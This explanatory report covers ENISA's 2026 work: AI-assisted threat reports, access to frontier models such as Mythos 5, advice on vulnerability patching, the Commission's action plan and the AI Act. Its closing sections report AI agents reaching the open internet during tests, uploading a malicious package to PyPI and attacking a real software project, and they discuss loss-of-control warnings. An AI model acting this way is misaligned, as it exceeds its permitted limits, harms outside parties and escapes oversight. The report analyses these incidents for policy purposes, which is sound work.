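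The corrections did not fix everything. The January 2026 version of the Threat Landscape still has the claim about 80% of social engineering in its summary. It also still dates the Romanian court's decision to November 2024, although its footnote links to a court statement of 6 December. The footnotes for both claims lead to real pages, so finding these mistakes requires comparing the sentences with their sources, not just checking for dead links.

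George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, discussed ENISA's case alongside invented citations in a draft South African AI policy and a US government health report. She argued that governments should check citations routinely and could automate much of the work. Automated checks would have caught at least the dead links in ENISA's case.

ENISA adopted rules for its own use of AI in April 2026 and published them in June. In its *AI Policy*, ENISA (2026) requires people to check every public report, including its references and footnotes, before publication. Staff must always acknowledge the use of AI and, where possible, keep a record of their prompts. They may use AI to help with the initial drafting of some parts of a public document, but not to draft significant portions of it. The rules also apply to contractors.

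In a disclaimer in the 2026 Threat Landscape, the first edition since then, ENISA states that it made limited use of AI to help collect and process data, that experts reviewed all the results, and that the report contains no AI-generated content. It adds that all the references worked at the time of publication.

The disclaimer is much better than saying nothing. However, the use it describes is more sensitive than editing. Outsiders can easily find a wrong footnote, but if an AI tool puts incidents in the wrong category, the percentages change, and outsiders cannot check them without the underlying data. The policy requires people to verify any data that AI has helped to put together, and it bans AI as the sole method of analysing public data. The disclaimer does not give an error rate or identify the steps AI helped with.

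### The state of cybersecurity in November 2026

ENISA also reports every two years on the state of cybersecurity in the Union, including the threats member states face and how well prepared they are. It published the latest report on 10 November 2026. The agency rated the threat level in 2025 and 2026 as "substantial" and named geopolitical instability and breakthroughs in AI as two of the causes, according to Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*.

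ENISA had also rated the threat level "substantial" in its first such report, in December 2024. The rating meant that attackers were probably targeting organisations directly or getting in through recently discovered vulnerabilities, and that serious disruption was a realistic possibility. ENISA manager Florian Pennings also called the level substantial in a February 2026 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, but the rating is so broad that it can stay the same even if attacks become considerably faster.

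EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) reported that the member states scored an average of 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's cybersecurity index, which measures their maturity, capabilities and resources. Because the index measures preparation, it can improve while the threat stays just as high. The average can also hide a badly prepared country, which attackers could choose to target.

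ENISA's language on AI was stronger in Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) than in the Threat Landscape. Euronews also reported that AI was shrinking the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* that ideology remained the main cause of incidents and that AI multiplied their effect.

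*EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. ENISA had already found in its 2025 Threat Landscape that attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities on a large scale within days of disclosure. These providers were therefore far too slow even before AI made attackers any faster, and their customers are also exposed because the providers run systems for them.

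## ENISA and frontier AI models in 2026

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most people. Such a model could help software makers find flaws in their products, but also help criminals break into systems. Anthropic therefore did not release it to the public and gave access only to selected organisations, none of them EU institutions, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

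### Five months to get Mythos

On 4 May ENISA began drafting its advice on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, although it could not use Mythos. That month 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, calling for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI had meanwhile given the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

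Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model after it met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. ENISA did not have the model yet. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

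In June Anthropic gave a newer model, Mythos 5, to selected partners and released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, so Anthropic switched them off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). After the US lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Fable 5 returned to the public, but at first only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

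On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA had also received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and the new GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Astra reached ENISA about a week after its release on 3 September, while Mythos arrived five months after the first announcement and more than three months after the offer. Techzine reported that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

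The US order explains only part of the delay, because the Commission made its announcement more than two months after the order ended. The Commission has not said whether the political pressure helped.

ENISA could test Chinese open-weight models without negotiating access, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Lepassaar told Politico on 7 October that the agency was testing a couple of them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. By then ENISA also had access to advanced Google models. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is running a wider study of Chinese, American and European models on its own secure computers. Neither body has published results comparing the Chinese models with Mythos.

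### Why fixing flaws becomes the bottleneck

ENISA published its advice, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, in July. The paper draws on talks with national authorities, companies, open-source developers and academics. It does not draw on tests of Mythos 5, because ENISA had finished the text in June.

ENISA argues that frontier models have made vulnerabilities much quicker and easier to find. The search used to take skilled people a lot of time, which limited how many vulnerabilities attackers and defenders could find. ENISA gives the example of an organisation that had about 80 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began to use tools based on frontier AI, the number rose to about 500 a day.

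The work that follows does not speed up nearly as much:

1. Somebody has to check that each flaw is real and that the patch, which an AI may have written, does not create a new one. Minor flaws also need attention, because a model can combine several of them into a working attack.
2. Somebody has to approve the patch. Large organisations often have a board that authorises changes to important systems. ENISA calls the mismatch between the board's pace and the attacker's the "authority gap".
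3. The organisation has to install the patch, which may interrupt its service. Some old products no longer get patches at all.

A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed. Suppose the electricity supplier in ENISA's 2023 example runs a program whose maker releases a patch on Monday morning. An attacker with a good AI model might have a working exploit by lunchtime. If the supplier waits for its board to meet on Thursday before installing the patch, it is in more danger for those three days than it was before the patch came out.

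A particular problem for open-source software is that a few volunteers often maintain code that thousands of companies use. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, shut down a reporting programme in January 2026 because they could not cope with the number of poor AI-written reports. ENISA heard from industry that the reports had improved a lot in the following months. Better reports help security, but they don't reduce the maintainers' workload, because maintainers can't ignore a correct report.

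### How good the evidence is

The figure of 500 vulnerabilities a day comes from one representative of an unnamed organisation. At that rate, the organisation would find 45,000 in a 90-day quarter, 90 times as many as it found in the first quarter of 2026. ENISA does not say how long the rate lasted, or whether all 500 were confirmed vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. A temporary burst when the organisation first ran the tools on years of old code seems more likely than a permanent rate. The example is good evidence that an organisation can suddenly start finding vulnerabilities faster than it can fix them, but other organisations can't use it to estimate how many they will find.

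ENISA also expects that open-weight models may match the frontier models within 9 to 12 months, or between spring and summer 2027. Anthropic's restrictions would then do much less to keep such abilities from criminals, who could run an equivalent model on their own computers. For this forecast, ENISA cites only a blog post by AISLE, a security company.

Other evidence makes the forecast plausible but doesn't settle the date. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) cited a finding that the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks general chatbot performance, not hacking ability. Developers can also train models to do well on tests, so scores may overstate the models' ability. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, wrote that informed observers had discounted the small gap for this reason until the Chinese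 model GLM 5.2 made them less sure.

Several of the paper's other figures come from companies that sell security products. It cites "industry research" for the claims that attackers can use a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of disclosure and typically steal data 72 minutes after getting in. Such companies see many real attacks, so their data is useful, but they also sell the faster detection that ENISA recommends. The paper also quotes supporting statements from CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, and from the Dutch, Belgian and Irish authorities, but these are mostly judgements rather than measurements.

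Many of the IT service providers in ENISA's November report take months to patch critical systems, so the case for faster patching holds even if the 15-minute figure is wrong.

### Automatic patching and human approval

ENISA advises organisations to fix the flaws that attackers are most likely to use first, and to design their networks as if an intruder were already inside. It wants them to detect and respond to attacks in less than ten minutes. It says national authorities should scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses and plan for several large incidents at once. At EU level, ENISA suggests using common tests of models' hacking abilities and training European defensive models on anonymised incident data. It also admits that it, manufacturers and national CSIRTs may need more capacity to handle a large wave of vulnerabilities.

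The advice on human control is harder to follow. ENISA writes that providers of critical services "may be forced to use autonomous patching", because approval is too slow. It also recommends "human-gated triage", in which people decide what to deal with first, and wants human review "firmly in the loop". That review will be limited when people have under ten minutes to respond to an attack.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if people decide in advance which systems may update themselves. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of disabling the electricity supplier's forecasting server for two days, while waiting for approval carries a 5% chance of a break-in that takes ten days to repair. The expected loss is 0.02 days with automatic patching and 0.5 days with waiting, so the server should update itself. But a failed update to substation control equipment could cut off people's electricity,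 so the supplier might reasonably require approval there and isolate the equipment until a person has tested the patch.

ENISA mentions weighing the risks statistically but does not work out a rule like this. It also biases the comparison by describing downtime as a risk and an AI-driven breach as a "near-certainty". Elsewhere in the paper, it recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use each flaw. Those estimates would be of little use if a breach were nearly certain every time.

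The European Commission's IT department plans to use automated AI defences against high-risk attacks on the Commission's own networks, according to *European Commission plans to use AI to respond faster to cyberattacks* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a document obtained by Politico.

### ENISA's work under the Commission's action plan

The Commission published its own response on 7 July. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives ENISA a part in five of its first six key actions:

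| Task | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for access to advanced models | With the Commission, draw up criteria for which European organisations should get access and on what terms | End of 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | With the JRC, let operators and authorities try AI tools on simulated networks | End of 2026 |
| Guidance | Advise organisations on AI-powered attacks and on using AI safely in defence | From the third quarter of 2026 |
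| Vulnerability management | Prepare the European Vulnerability Database and the Single Reporting Platform for many more AI-found flaws | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Open-source campaign | Match important projects with sponsors that can lend them skilled people or AI tools | First pilot by the end of 2026 |

The blueprint responds to the trouble over Mythos. The Commission complains that AI companies often use unclear criteria to choose who gets their models, and it wants a plan for what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The blueprint could speed up negotiations by giving both sides terms to start from. But because it will only be guidance, it could not have forced Anthropic to hand over Mythos or overruled the US order.

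In early October, Stanciuc reported that the testing platform was due to open by the end of the year. There is no public sign that it had opened by early December. Participants will need their own access to a model and will pay their own costs. A hospital could therefore use the platform to try a model on a copy of its network, but would not get access to Mythos through it.

The open-source software campaign most directly addresses the bottleneck described in ENISA's paper, because it offers maintainers help with repairs and not just more reports. The parts of the plan that assign these tasks set deadlines but promise ENISA no extra staff, even though the agency already considers its resources tight.

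### What the AI Act requires, and who enforces it

ENISA tests models by agreement with the companies, while the AI Act places legal duties on those companies. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could cause serious harm across the EU, for example by helping with large cyberattacks. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, wherever they are based. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, which also commits them to evaluations by qualified outsiders and to reporting the results.

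These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and in extreme cases a company may have to withdraw its model from the EU market.

ENISA has no enforcement role under the AI Act, and the Commission states that the testing platform is not meant to check compliance with the act. The Next Web was therefore misleading when it presented ENISA's access to Mythos as one of the first examples of the act at work. ENISA could tell the AI Office about a worrying result, but only the AI Office could order Anthropic to act on it.

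Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argued that access to models is not enough, because companies still partly decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough. She proposed a public classification of these choices so that the office could compare them.

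### Lepassaar on attack, defence and AI agents

In a June 2023 statement quoted in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*, Lepassaar said that to secure AI "we need to scrutinise how these systems work". At the time he spoke mainly about protecting AI systems, but by autumn 2026 he was talking about what they could do to other software.

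In an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, summarised on 1 October in Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026), Lepassaar said that models trained on large amounts of open-source code can be very effective at finding vulnerabilities and are fairly good at exploiting them. Fixing the flaws often takes longer and needs more human involvement. Criminals increasingly use AI to look for weaknesses, and experts compare its present abilities to those of a hacker given a powerful boost. ENISA made a similar argument in July. On this view, both sides can use AI, but it currently helps attackers more, at least until defenders can repair software faster.

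ERR also asked him about AI agents, after several reports that they had broken into companies' systems without human oversight. Lepassaar replied that agents are not conscious and do not act independently. They are programs that use a language model in repeated cycles, planning a step, analysing the result and adjusting until they reach a goal. People set the goal and the limits. He thinks problems arise when people give an agent too much freedom, underestimate what it can do or design it badly, and that the loopholes agents exploit are instructions people made too flexible.

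A week earlier, AI researchers and company executives had warned at the United Nations that AI could escape human control and seriously threaten humanity, Daily Baltic reported. OpenAI board member Paul Christiano had warned in September that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of a "catastrophic" loss of control to an acceptable level, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026).

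Dan Bogdanov, who heads the information security institute at the Estonian company Cybernetica, was more skeptical than Lepassaar. In ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026), he called talk of machines breaking into servers on their own a smokescreen for more ordinary security and economic risks, and said it served stock-market interests. Executives may well gain from making their products sound powerful, but that doesn't explain Christiano's warning well, since a board member doesn't usually help a company's share price by calling the company unsafe.

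Lepassaar's account fits how some of the incidents began. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during tests that people had set up wrongly. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Better barriers might well have prevented this.

Loose limits are only part of the explanation, however. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. The testers had left internet access on, which supports Lepassaar. But the institute also reported that telling the model in a rerun that its target was a real outsider did not make an attack less likely, so the problem lies with the model as well as with its limits.

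Much of the disagreement is over the word "independently". Lepassaar is right to reject the idea that agents are conscious or have goals unrelated to their tasks, which the incidents do not support. But agents do choose their own steps, including harmful ones that nobody requested, and they don't need to be conscious to do so. ENISA itself wrote in July that frontier models can run "entire autonomous attack campaigns".

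The incidents only partly support the warnings at the UN. They are evidence that capable models sometimes get past weak barriers and harm outsiders, but they do not show that people would be unable to stop such a model, or how likely a threat to humanity is. Those claims are about future models, so they are based more on the speed of progress than on anything an agent has done so far.

Lepassaar's remedy of giving agents less freedom and clearer instructions is sensible whichever side is right. It will get harder to apply as models improve, because people have to find the loopholes before the agent does. These models are especially good at finding weaknesses that people have missed.
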